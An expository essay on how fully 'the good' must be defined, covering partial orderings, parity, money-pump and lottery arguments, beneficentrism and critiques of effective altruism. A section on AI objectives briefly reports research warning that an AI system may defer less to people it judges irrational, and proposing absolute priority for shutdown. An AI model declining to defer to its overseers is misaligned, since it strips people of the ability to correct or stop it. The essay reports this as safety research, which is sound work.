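# How precisely must "the good" be defined? Directional and totalising accounts, and what they mean for cooperation

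## What makes a definition of the good strong or weak

An account of the good is a set of claims about which states of the world are better than others. Some accounts make one modest claim, such as that a world with less disease is better than a world with more. Others rank every possible state of the world and add that everyone must bring about the best one they can. How much an account should try to settle is an ethical question. It is also a practical one, because people who do not share a moral theory still have to work together.

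Suppose Hana and Joel agree that fewer children should die of malaria. Hana thinks an animal's pain matters as much as the same pain in a human, values a painting only for what people get out of it, and cares as much about people who will live in a thousand years as about people alive today. Joel gives animals little weight, would want a great painting to survive even if nobody ever saw it again, and thinks future generations can look after themselves. They each have a thousand pounds and know of a charity that hands out bed nets. What must they settle before they can give the money together?

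To fund the nets together, the donors need to agree that nets are better than leaving the money in the bank, which they do, and they need roughly the same beliefs about what the nets will achieve. They don't yet need to agree about animals, paintings or the year 3000. Even this much agreement may not be enough. If Hana thinks she must always do the most good she can, and that a campaign against factory farming does more good per pound, she cannot give to the nets, even though she approves of them. If she thinks only that helping others is important, and has set aside some money for joint projects, the disagreement about animals need never come up.

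### The basic terms

An outcome is the whole state of the world that follows from a choice. The world in which Hana and Joel buy nets is one outcome, and the world in which they keep the money is another.

"Good" is harder to define because the word has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* separates them. A sharp knife is good as a knife, a friend can be good for Jack, and it can simply be good that you came. Talk of good outcomes relies on this last use, which some philosophers distrust. Peter Geach thought such sentences were shorthand for "good of its kind", and Judith Jarvis Thomson for "good for someone". A utilitarian can reply to Geach that a state of affairs may itself be a kind of thing, so that a good outcome is good in the same way as a good knife.

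"Better than" compares two outcomes, as when we say it is better if ten children catch malaria than if twenty do. The natural model is "taller than". People can see that one woman is taller than another without knowing either one's height or having met the tallest woman alive. Being tall means being taller than enough people in some comparison group. If "good" works like "tall", comparisons come first and judgements of goodness rest on them. Many philosophers write as if the order were reversed, and some hold that a complete list of what is better than what would still leave out the important matter of what is good.

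A value framework is a set of claims about which outcomes are better, how much that matters, and what people should do about it. For example, Joel might believe that health and great art both improve the world, that health usually takes priority, and that everyone with a decent income should give some of it away.

The best-known framework is utilitarianism, the view that one ought always to promote overall well-being. A utilitarian doctor with a single dose of medicine gives it to whoever will gain most from it. The chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* in *An Introduction to Utilitarianism* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2024) divides the view into four elements and defines each. One is consequentialism, the view that one ought always to promote overall value. A consequentialist keeps a promise because of what follows from keeping it, and would break it to save a life. In *Welfarist, Maximizing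 Consequentialism*, the blogger ozymandias (2025) contrasts this with the Jewish dietary laws. People who keep kosher follow the rule because it is the rule, without weighing the covenant against the taste of a bacon cheeseburger.

Welfarism is the view that an outcome is good only to the extent that it is good for someone. A welfarist would rescue the Mona Lisa only for the sake of the people who might look at it. The view is less narrow than it sounds because, as ozymandias points out, freedom, virtue and beauty can all count as good for a person. Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal benefits, whoever receives them, so curing a stranger's child is as good as curing one's own if both children gain the same. Aggregationism holds that the value of an outcome equals the sum of the value of the lives in it, so improving five lives is five times as good as improving one, if each life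 improves by the same amount.

Classical utilitarianism is narrower still. Its supporters hold that well-being is only pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience, and that more total well-being is always better, whether it comes from making existing people happier or from adding happy people.

### What is good and what one ought to do

A theory of the good covers which outcomes are better than others. It differs from a theory of what one ought to do, which covers which acts people must, may or must not perform. Consequentialists derive the second from the first. Other people do not, or not entirely, so two people who rank outcomes identically can disagree about what to do.

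An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where the two theories give different answers. Suppose someone can either commit a murder or let two people die. If every death is equally bad, a consequentialist has to recommend the murder. She can avoid this by changing her theory of the good so that a murder is more than twice as bad as an ordinary death. But suppose instead that someone could prevent two murders by committing one. Two murders are worse than one however bad a murder is, so she can't avoid recommending the murder by adjusting how bad murder is. Most people still think the person should not commit it, at least when the numbers are this small.

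They believe that a person's own murders bear on her choices in a way that other people's murders do not. Philosophers call this an agent-centred constraint. No single ranking of outcomes shared by everybody can reproduce it, so some philosophers give each person a separate ranking. For example, the murders Franz commits are worse relative to Franz than the murders Jens commits. Whether value relative to a person exists is highly controversial.

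So even if Hana defined the good completely, she would still need to explain to Joel what she thinks either of them has to do.

### Five questions about strength

People who complain that a moral view is too strong, or too weak to be useful, often have different features in mind. It helps to distinguish at least five.

One way a definition of the good can be stronger or weaker is in what it counts as good. Almost anyone can accept that well-being is good, including Joel, who can add paintings to the list. Welfarism, the view that only well-being is good, excludes Joel, as well as egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself, even where it benefits some people and harms none. Defining well-being as nothing but pleasant experience also excludes people who think knowledge or friendship is good for someone whether or not she enjoys it.

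A definition of the good is also stronger the more pairs of outcomes it ranks. Someone may be certain that fewer malaria deaths are better, other things equal, and have no view on whether saving thirty children is better than saving a cathedral. She may even think there is nothing to find out, because neither outcome is better and they are not equally good either. A partial ordering, meaning a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked, allows for this. Adding up well-being ranks every pair, because each outcome gets a total and any two totals can be compared. But it also implies things that some people reject, such as that preventing enough mild headaches is better than saving a life. Choices under uncertainty need a further rule. The usual rule multiplies the value of each result by its probability, so a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives and is better than a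 50% chance of saving 150, which is worth 75. A person could rank every certain outcome and still reject this conclusion.

A definition of the good can also specify how much weight the good carries against a person's other aims. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the textbook's three writers, coined a name for an intermediate answer in *Beneficentrism* (2021). Beneficentrism is the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and, in his later wording, that it should be among one's central life projects. Chappell leaves room for other values as long as they do not overwhelm welfare. A reader of the post objected that time and energy are limited, so other causes, such as resisting oppression, might crowd out beneficence. The definition gives welfare a rough weight but does not settle how large a share of a person's time and energy should go to helping others.

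People can agree on how to rank outcomes and still disagree about whether one must merely improve things, do enough, or maximise. In an example from *Types of Utilitarianism*, Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. On a maximising view, only saving 1,000 is right, and saving 999 is wrong, just as saving nobody is. A satisficing view requires only an outcome that is good enough, so saving 999 and saving 1,000 may both be right. On a scalar view, acts are better or worse by degrees and none is required. Saving 999 is far better than saving nobody, and saving 1,000 is slightly better still.

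Finally, some part of life may be exempt. *In defence of moral laxity* (2024), a blogger's reply to Chappell, defends a large exemption. It argues that people have a duty to promote the welfare of those they deal with directly, such as family, friends and co-workers. Towards everyone else they have a duty not to cause certain harms, and any help beyond that is admirable but optional. An exemption is different from low weight. Somebody who gives away a tenth of her income may let cost-effectiveness alone decide how that tenth is used, without considering it when she spends the rest.

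The table places five positions on these questions. "Open" means that people who hold the position can answer either way.

| Position | What counts as good | Pairs of outcomes ranked | Weight against other aims | Improve, do enough or maximise | Exempt parts of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim that some changes are improvements | Open | A few | Open | Open | Open |
| Beneficentrism | Well-being, perhaps with other goods | Many: numbers count, but gaps may remain | High, not exclusive | Open | Open, if helping others stays a central project |
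| Satisficing utilitarianism | Only well-being | All | Decisive up to the threshold | Do enough | No area of life, but free choice above the threshold |
| Maximising with limits | Open, often well-being | Enough to find the best option within the limits | Decisive within the limits | Maximise within the limits | Everything outside the limits |
| Classical utilitarianism | Only happiness and suffering | All | Decisive everywhere | Maximise | None |

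The top row is weak enough that almost everyone accepts some instance of it. ozymandias imagines a genie offering to eliminate hookworm, a parasite that infects children, with no side effects. Everyone says yes. The bottom row is the usual statement of classical utilitarianism, though many leading utilitarians now prefer a scalar version and would change the entry under "maximise".

Positions further down the table tend to be stronger, but a view can be very strong in one column and weak in the next. Satisficing utilitarians rank as many outcomes as classical utilitarians do but require much less. Chappell (2019), in *Overriding Virtue*, argues that impartial maximising is correct within the domain of beneficence, so that the reasons of beneficence favour saving many distant people over a few nearby ones, but he denies that beneficence is the only moral norm. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing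 Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, limits maximising by resources instead. He reads effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, as maximising only with the resources people dedicate to that goal. Some forms of egoism, as ozymandias notes, are maximising but hardly demanding, because each person must maximise only her own good.

Conversely, a man might rank very few outcomes, having firm views only about torture, yet put preventing torture ahead of everything else in his life. His account of the good is thin, but Joel would probably find him a more difficult partner than a satisficing utilitarian with an opinion on every possible world.

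A definition's strength in theory also differs from its strength in daily conduct. Utilitarians distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people use to decide what to do. Almost all of them advise against calculating consequences from day to day and recommend ordinary rules about honesty and promises, because they expect these to lead to better results. A classical utilitarian may therefore keep an agreement with Joel as reliably as anyone, but her reason is still that keeping it is for the best.

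### "Directional" and "totalising"

"Directional" and "totalising" are recent, informal labels with no agreed definitions. Chappell (2025), in *Marginal Persuasion*, recommends asking which direction of change would be an improvement. He can understand why people reject full-blown "totalizing" views, which push beneficence to extremes where puzzles arise, but he thinks their proponents get something right about ordinary cases and that most people should move at least some way towards them. Manheim uses "totalizing" for a principle that takes up all of a person's resources, and denies that effective altruists must give the cause everything they have.

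A directional account identifies which changes are improvements without ranking every outcome or naming the best one. A totalising account gives promoting the good priority over every other aim in every choice. The first definition concerns how many outcomes an account ranks, and the second concerns how much weight the good gets and whether any aims or choices are exempt, so an account can be both, one or neither. The man preoccupied with torture holds an account that is both. A satisficing utilitarian's account is neither, because it ranks every outcome but lets her put her own aims first once she has done enough. Classical utilitarianism is totalising but not directional. Beneficentrism is not totalising, and whether it is directional depends on how completely a particular beneficentrist wants to rank outcomes.

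## Judging some outcomes better without ranking them all

A directional account has to rank some outcomes and leave others unranked without contradicting itself. Economists and philosophers have learned a lot about such partial rankings, and their definitions show how much people with unsettled values may already agree on.

### Complete and partial orderings

An ordering is complete if, for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Height gives a complete ordering of people, while ancestry gives only a partial one. A woman comes before her daughter, and the daughter before her own son, but two cousins have no position relative to each other, and it would be odd to call that a tie.

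Both kinds of ordering have to be transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. So a person who has made only a few judgements may have committed herself to many more.

A common way to build a partial ordering is to take several complete rankings and keep only the comparisons they agree on. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, give the general form: x ranks at least as high as y exactly when every function in a family of scoring functions gives x at least as high a score. In their example, a woman finds fame and love only roughly comparable. One of her scoring functions gives fame twice the weight of love, and the other does the reverse. The functions disagree about whether one unit of fame is better than one unit of love, so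 she leaves that pair unranked. But she ranks two units of fame above one of love, because one function scores the fame higher and the other scores them equally.

### Four policies and a range of weights

Suppose a city council has to adopt one of four policies. It scores each from 0 to 10 on health and on liberty. The councillors all accept the scores but disagree about how much weight to give health relative to liberty. A policy's overall score is its health score times the weight on health, plus its liberty score times the weight on liberty, and the two weights add up to 1.

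| Policy | Health | Liberty | Overall, health weight 0.3 | Overall, health weight 0.5 | Overall, health weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

If the councillors haven't agreed on any weights, they can rank only one of the six pairs that the four policies make. They can put A above B, because A scores higher on both health and liberty. In every other pair, one policy is ahead on health and the other on liberty, so someone could defend either order.

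Suppose every councillor accepts that the weight on health lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Overall scores change linearly with the weight, so comparing them at the two ends of the range is enough. A beats B and C at both ends, and D beats B, which settles three of the six pairs. The other three depend on the weight. As the weight on health rises, C overtakes B at one-third, A overtakes D at three-sevenths (about 0.43), and C overtakes D at six-elevenths (about 0.55). If the councillors agreed on a weight of exactly 0.5, all six pairs would be settled, and the order would be A, D, C, B.

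So the council can rank half the pairs without settling its main dispute. But the councillors did have to agree to limit the weight on health. C beats A whenever health gets more than three-quarters of the weight, so a single councillor who cares almost only about health could undo the ranking of A above C. Admitting another weighting can remove pairs from the shared ranking but never add any. McCarthy and colleagues also consider a stricter condition for groups. If one member cannot compare x with y, the group may not rank x at least as high as y, even if everybody else does.

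A's overall score is higher than C's at every weight the councillors accept, even though the ranges of their scores overlap (6.6 to 7.4 for A, 4.8 to 7.2 for C). Comparing only the ranges would therefore be a mistake. In *Modeling parity and incomparability*, Rabinowicz (2007) rejects a model of value by the philosopher Joshua Gert that compares ranges of how strongly a rational person may prefer each item. Rabinowicz instead works with whole rankings and keeps whatever all the permissible ones share.

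### Optimal and maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option is better than. In a complete ranking, the optimal and maximal options are the same. With weights between 0.3 and 0.7, A and D are both maximal but no option is optimal, because neither A nor D is at least as good as the other. The councillors can still rule out B and C.

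An incomplete ranking can have a best option. If the councillors narrow the range to 0.45 to 0.7, A is better than the other three options, and they can adopt it without deciding whether C is better than D.

Sen uses Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks, to illustrate the danger of waiting for an optimal option. On the reading that interests him, the ass cannot rank the haystacks. Either would be a maximal choice, and starving is clearly worse than both.

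However, maximality can be a weak standard. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) describes research on how to allocate donated livers in the United States. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each. They could then discard any rule if another did better on one measure and no worse on the others, and they left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. This removes clear mistakes, but it also leaves absurd options in place if nobody rules out any weighting of the objectives. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Because only the second option includes cake, comparing the two one objective at a time eliminates neither. To get a useful partial ordering, people have to reject some weightings as unreasonable.

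The council can't use the ranking to choose between A and D. It could toss a coin, bargain or let the mayor decide. But it can at least rule out B and C first, much as Sen thinks people can remove injustices without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be.

### Why pairs go unranked

Sometimes a ranking has gaps because people disagree. Each councillor may have a complete ranking of her own, but the council has no common ranking of the pairs of outcomes its members disagree about. They can vote, try to persuade each other, or leave those pairs unranked and cooperate on the ones they agree about.

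Sometimes one person is unsure. Hana, the donor from the malaria example, might suspect that an animal's pain has a correct weight without knowing what it is. Reading and reflection might narrow the range of weights she finds plausible. She could also give each moral view a probability and average their scores. Szabo and Modgil (2025) develop this approach for AI systems in *Accounting for Context*. Averaging would give her a complete ranking again, so uncertainty alone does not force anyone to leave outcomes unranked.

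Other choices seem to stay hard even when there is nothing left to find out. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang points out that the choice would probably still be hard if the student knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative to set out the possible responses to cases like this. Some philosophers think that one was more creative or that they were equally creative, even if nobody can tell which of these is true. Others think that no comparison holds between them. A third group thinks that "more creative" is vague here, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. Chang proposes that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and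 they are not equally good, a relation she calls being "on a par".

Rabinowicz clarifies parity by defining value in terms of preference. On his account, x is better than y if rationality requires preferring x, and the two are equally good if it requires indifference. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer x and also permissible to prefer y. They are incomparable if every permissible preference ordering leaves the two unranked relative to each other. If a reasonable councillor could hold any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, then A and D are on a par, because some of those weights favour A and others favour D.

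### The small-improvement argument

The usual way to tell whether two options are unranked rather than equal is to make one of them slightly better. In Chang's example, someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
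3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the extra $1,000 would put the legal career ahead.
5. It does not, so the two careers are not equally good. Neither is better, so they are unranked or on a par.

The four policies behave in the same way. If D's liberty score rises from 9 to 9.1, D is better than it was, but it still loses to A at a health weight of 0.7 and beats A at 0.3. If the councillors had instead agreed on a health weight of exactly three-sevenths, A and D would tie, and the same small improvement would put D ahead.

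Critics such as Donald Regan reply that people may be wrong about the first and third steps. Perhaps one career is better and the person choosing can't see it. Chang answers with an example about taste. Someone tries coffee and jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

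This establishes that some pairs fail the test for equality, but a critic could accept it for drinks and deny it for careers or public policies. For those cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, argue, take outside opinions and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Anyone who thinks they are mistaken has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. The reply has some force, but it is weaker than the drinks case, because a committee might well reach the same conclusion if there were a small difference that was hard to detect.

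Chang has another version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. Suppose that a single dollar can never turn a legal career from worse than a philosophical one into better. Adding enough dollars still makes the legal career better, and taking enough away makes it worse, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then turn it from worse into better, which contradicts the supposition, so the careers cannot be equally good at that salary either.

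As Chang acknowledges, that looks uncomfortably like the old argument that nobody is bald because one hair never makes the difference. She spends the last part of her paper arguing that hard comparisons are not just borderline cases of "better". A similar worry affects her argument that such pairs are comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Improving the sculptor in small steps, each in one respect, would eventually make him as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Rabinowicz notes that if comparability is vague, this too may be a version of the argument about baldness. The case that there are gaps is therefore stronger than the case that parity is the right account of them.

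### The money-pump argument

A person whose ranking has gaps may be open to exploitation. Suppose a councillor with no settled weights between 0.3 and 0.7 has the right to have A adopted. A lobbyist offers to swap it for D. She finds neither better, so she agrees. The lobbyist then offers to swap D for a worse version of A that scores 7 on health instead of 8. She does not rank this against D either, so she agrees again. She now has something worse than A, whatever the weights. Defenders of completeness conclude that gaps are irrational, because someone with a complete ranking could always refuse a series of trades that ended this way.

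The councillor was permitted, but not required, to make each swap. She can also protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. She may then accept D, but having given up A, she must turn down the worse version of A. Or, if she knows what the lobbyist will offer, she can look ahead and reject any plan that ends with something worse than A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on similar replies by Elliott Thornley and others, and holds that an agent can avoid exploitation without a ranking that fits a single utility function.

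A drawback of these policies is that what someone may choose depends on her past choices. The councillor may not accept the worse version of A, but a colleague with the same values who started with D may, even though both now hold D and face the same offer. Critics find this arbitrary. Defenders can answer that people often let earlier decisions bind them, for instance when they make a plan and stick to it. To avoid the money pump, someone with an incomplete ranking needs a memory or a plan, but she doesn't have to complete the ranking.

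### Two principles about lotteries

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents a newer argument against incompleteness, based on two principles for comparing lotteries, which are choices whose results depend on chance.

Negative Dominance is the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. Personal Good is the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. It applies only when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. Both principles seem hard to deny.

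Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A coin toss decides which lives two people will lead.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, with slightly better lives | Both are bankers |

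Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker. Lottery 2 produces either two bankers or two artists, who are slightly better off than the artist in Lottery 1. If the artist's and banker's lives are incomparable, it seems that both outcomes of Lottery 2 must be incomparable with one of each. No outcome of Lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better. But Ann has an even chance of being an artist or a banker in either lottery, and the artist's life is better in Lottery 2. The same is true for Ben. Both have better prospects under Lottery 2, so by Personal Good it is better. Either the two lives are comparable or one of the principles is false.

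Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from lives to whole populations, so it also threatens views on which equality and total welfare trade off only imprecisely. They describe several ways to resist it. Egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it can favour a lottery certain to produce inequality over one certain to produce equality. One might also doubt that a prospect can be good for a person at all, since nobody benefits from how her life might have gone. Neither objection has much to do with incompleteness.

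The more natural reply is to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle, on which Lottery 2 can be better if every admissible way of completing the ranking makes some outcome of Lottery 2 better than some outcome of Lottery 1. Which outcomes these are may vary from one completion to another. Two improved artists are better than one of each if the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, and two bankers are better than one of each if the banker's life is better. Lottery 2 meets the condition in both cases, so the contradiction disappears.

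The reply is especially convincing when gaps come from disagreement. Suppose half the members of a panel think the artist's life is much better, the other half think the banker's life is much better, and all of them judge lotteries by expected total welfare. They all prefer Lottery 2, because on either view its expected total is that of Lottery 1 plus the small improvement. But no outcome of Lottery 2 is unanimously considered better than any outcome of Lottery 1. The panel's shared ranking therefore violates Negative Dominance, even though no member has made a mistake.

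Negative Dominance also conflicts with Personal Good in some cases where the ranking of outcomes has no gaps. Tarsney and colleagues construct a lottery with no upper limit on the number of people. Anyone who comes to exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life, but total welfare is certain to be negative. In a mirror-image lottery, everyone has only a one-third chance of a good life, but total welfare is certain to be positive. Personal Good favours the first lottery, and a utilitarian who adds up welfare can't accept that without giving up Negative Dominance. So even someone with a complete ranking has reason to doubt that both principles always hold. But several philosophers who defend incompleteness rely on a stronger relative of Negative Dominance, and they would have to abandon it because even the weaker principle conflicts with Personal Good in this case.

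### Partially ordered objectives for AI systems

Much of machine learning relies on an objective function, which gives each result a single score for the system to maximise. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued against using such functions for high-stakes decisions. He starts from proofs in population ethics that appear to show that plausible judgements about populations contradict one another.

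Three invented worlds show how this happens. In Small, a million people each have a welfare level of 100. In Mixed, the same people each have 101, and a hundred million others have lives barely worth living, at level 1. In Equal, all 101 million people have level 3. Mixed seems better than Small, because everyone in Small gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Equal seems better than Mixed, because total welfare rises from 201 million to 303 million and everybody shares it equally. But Small seems better than Equal, where every life is barely worth living. These three judgements form a cycle, so no objective function can match all of them.

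Eckersley proposes that a system should leave some of these judgements open. Its objective could be a partial ordering, or a set of complete rankings, each with a probability. He proves that the earlier impossibility results then set a minimum on how much must stay uncertain. With a partial ordering, at least two judgements must stay open. If the system left open only the choice between Small and Equal, it would still rank Equal above Mixed and Mixed above Small, and transitivity would put Equal above Small. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three judgements, so if the system assigns probabilities to rankings, at least one judgement must have at least a one-in-three chance of being broken. Eckersley also offers two conjectures linking uncertainty in a system's objectives to the risk of severe unintended consequences.

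*On Controllability of AI* (2020) later quoted his discussion of the impossibility results at length, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list him among the critics of building AI around human preferences. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) studies how a system can plan with a partial ordering, when the user has ranked only some of her goals and the results of actions are uncertain. Its example is a robot bee that pollinates a garden according to the owner's partly ordered wishes.

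A system also has to learn which options people can't rank, but the usual training data obscure this because developers often show people two answers and make them pick one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look less than fully rational to the system. She may choose at random, and so reverse herself when shown the same pair again. This matters for safety because, in the models they study, a system has less reason to defer to someone it takes to be irrational, particularly if it is too sure of what she wants. They conclude that systems need to allow for incomplete preferences. They also want an instruction to shut down to outrank any amount of success at other tasks, so their proposal leaves some options unranked but gives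 shutdown absolute priority.

Szabo and Modgil keep the complete ranking but adjust the weights on different moral theories to suit the situation. A theory that depends on predicting consequences, for example, gets less weight for an action whose consequences the system cannot predict. As a result, one action can outrank another that every theory prefers. Suppose two theories score one action at 10 and 2, and another at 9 and 1. If the first theory gets a weight of 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, and the second theory gets the rest, the weighted averages are 2.8 and 5, so the second action wins. Szabo and Modgil accept that this can happen and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. Such a reversal can't happen in the council, because its members apply the same weights to both policies in a pair and rank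 one above the other only when every accepted weighting agrees.

Wang suggests building that rule into the system. It would contain several scoring models with slightly different weights and would prefer one option only when every model scored it higher. If every model scored two options as equal, it would treat them as equal. Otherwise, it would classify the choice as hard, and a small improvement to one option would usually leave the choice hard, as the small-improvement test requires. Wang has not tested this concept. The system would be slower and more expensive than a single model, and the designers would still have to decide which weights to include. It also couldn't always hand a hard choice to a person, because a self-driving car that did so would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous.

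## Helping others as one important aim, and how effective altruism defines itself

Hana and Joel can use a partial ranking to judge that buying bed nets is better than leaving their money in the bank, but not to decide how much of their money, or of their lives, to devote to improvements like this. Richard Yetter Chappell offers a rough answer with beneficentrism, the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be one of a person's central projects. Effective altruists have tried to give their movement a definition of about the same strength, and philosophers disagree about whether such a mild definition can still guide anyone.

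### How much follows from beneficentrism

In *Beneficentrism*, Chappell thinks almost all of utilitarianism's real-world importance comes from the claim that it is really important to help others, however distant or different they are. This claim is much milder than the theory's most controversial features, which are that it has no absolute rules against harming one person to help others and that it demands everyone do the most good they can. Chappell finds it understandable that philosophers discussing utilitarianism concentrate on those features.

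A beneficentrist can therefore refuse to kill one patient to save five others with his organs. She can devote much of her life to her own children, believe that beauty or knowledge matters for its own sake, and regard very large sacrifices as admirable rather than required. But she has to accept that if helping one stranger is important, helping a thousand is far more important.

The argument is plausible because the disputed cases seldom come up. Few people ever have to decide whether to kill one person to save five, but many have to decide what to do with spare money. Buying nets violates nobody's rights, so a utilitarian and a believer in strict rights can both recommend it, unless the believer in rights thinks strangers matter very little. Beneficentrism rules out that attitude, which Chappell suspects is common in practice, since most people don't seem to treat the general welfare as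 an especially important goal.

"Almost all" is too strong, though. A classical utilitarian would tell Hana to keep giving until another pound would reduce her welfare by as much as it raised other people's, and this would change her life more than almost anything else in the theory. Beneficentrism doesn't require this. Chappell left the phrase "central life projects" vague on purpose, because he thinks more is better and doesn't want to draw attention to a minimum. Readers of the post soon noticed the vagueness, and one pointed out that someone who spends twenty minutes working in a soup kitchen could say she was promoting the general welfare.

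Beneficentrism also leaves open much of the choice between causes. Another reader suggested that a person who gives 1% of her income to a group campaigning for farm animals may do more for welfare than one who gives 10% to the charities most people think of first. If they earn the same, the animal group would have to do more than ten times as much good per pound. Whether it does depends partly on how much a hen's suffering matters, and Hana and Joel disagree about that. Beneficentrism gives both of them a strong reason to help, but they need further claims about impartiality and cost-effectiveness to work out whom to help.

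### Chappell's test and Crary's objection

Chappell also suggests asking which way people should move from where they are now. In *Consider which direction of change would be an improvement*, he asks whether people should generally be slightly more or slightly less impartial than they are, and more or less attentive to scale and cost-effectiveness. He thinks the answers are obvious. A father can refuse to treat his daughter like a stranger and still think that most people in rich countries do too little for strangers. Chappell is more guarded about putting numbers on value. He calls such estimates highly fallible, but thinks that together with good judgement they are better than going by feel. Asking about the direction of change is not always decisive either, since he grants that a change for the worse sometimes leads to something better.

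Chappell aims the test at critics of effective altruism. McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, wrote that none of the philosophical critics he knew of rejected the movement's main goal, which he took to be relieving the suffering and early death that poverty and disease cause. Chappell complains that prominent critics neither admit that people should move in this direction nor argue that they shouldn't. He says he once asked the philosopher Alice Crary whether she saw any "moral risk" in discouraging effective altruism while children were dying of malaria for lack of donations, and that she would not seriously engage with the question.

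Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, cites an estimate that every $5,000 given to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, saves one child's life on average. At that rate, if a critic talks one person out of giving an extra $50,000 a year, about ten more people die each year.

Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, begins from a complaint that economists and political theorists had already made. Effective altruists' measurements work best for single interventions with quick results, so they favour these over political efforts to change the institutions that cause the suffering. Her case doesn't rest on the idea that strangers matter less. Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators. Of the eight farm-animal groups it rated highest for 2019, six worked mainly on better conditions within industrial farming. Crary accepts that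 such reforms can lessen the pain of many animals and might hasten the end of the industry, but says they might also help to preserve it.

An effective altruist can treat this as advice about measurement. Chappell argues that if the evidence as a whole suggests that working for political change is the better bet, effective altruists should do it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it.

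Crary has a deeper objection, which would undermine the dilemma itself. She denies that people can describe outcomes from a neutral standpoint, rank them, and then call an act right because it leads to the best one. She draws on Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and other mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophers. On their view, values are part of the social world, and only someone with a suitably trained sensibility can recognise them. Acting rightly means responding justly to the situation, which sometimes requires benefiting people and sometimes giving them what they are owed. Suppose a woman rightly repays a rich man instead of giving the money to a poor one. A consequentialist might say that fairness had led her to a worse outcome. Crary would say that nothing about the result was morally worse, because there is no measure of good outcomes outside morality by which to judge it. On her view,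 talk of doing "the most good" is therefore confused.

If Crary is right, effective altruists have to give up their central phrase, but not obviously Chappell's test. Crary treats benevolence as one of the ends within morality, so she could say that well-off people respond too little to distant suffering, and that responding justly would mean giving more. Her better reason for resisting the test is political. She thinks effective altruism has grown because it suits the economic institutions responsible for some of the harm it addresses, and that its money draws attention and funds away from people trying to change those institutions. She calls this "moral corruption". If the movement does work this way, moving in Chappell's direction could make things worse.

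This does answer Chappell's question, but it is a claim about effects, and Crary offers little evidence about their size. She mentions both a good and a bad possible effect of farm reforms without saying which is more likely. Her examples come mostly from animal advocacy and are little evidence about bed nets. We can therefore be fairly confident in the answer Chappell's test gives about giving more to prevent malaria, but less confident in its answer about the growth of a movement that advises on hundreds of millions of dollars of grants a year.

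### Taking utilitarianism apart

People often accept one part of effective altruism and reject another, so it helps to separate them. David Manheim, who holds that effective altruists maximise only with the resources they dedicate to the goal, has tried to distinguish the parts. He starts with beneficence, the nearly universal principle that people ought to do things for the good of others. Beneficentrism adds that this should take priority over at least some other aims. Effectiveness is a further claim, since a person might make generosity central to her life and hold that a generous act is good whatever it achieves. Impartiality is another, since someone could help very effectively but help only his neighbours.

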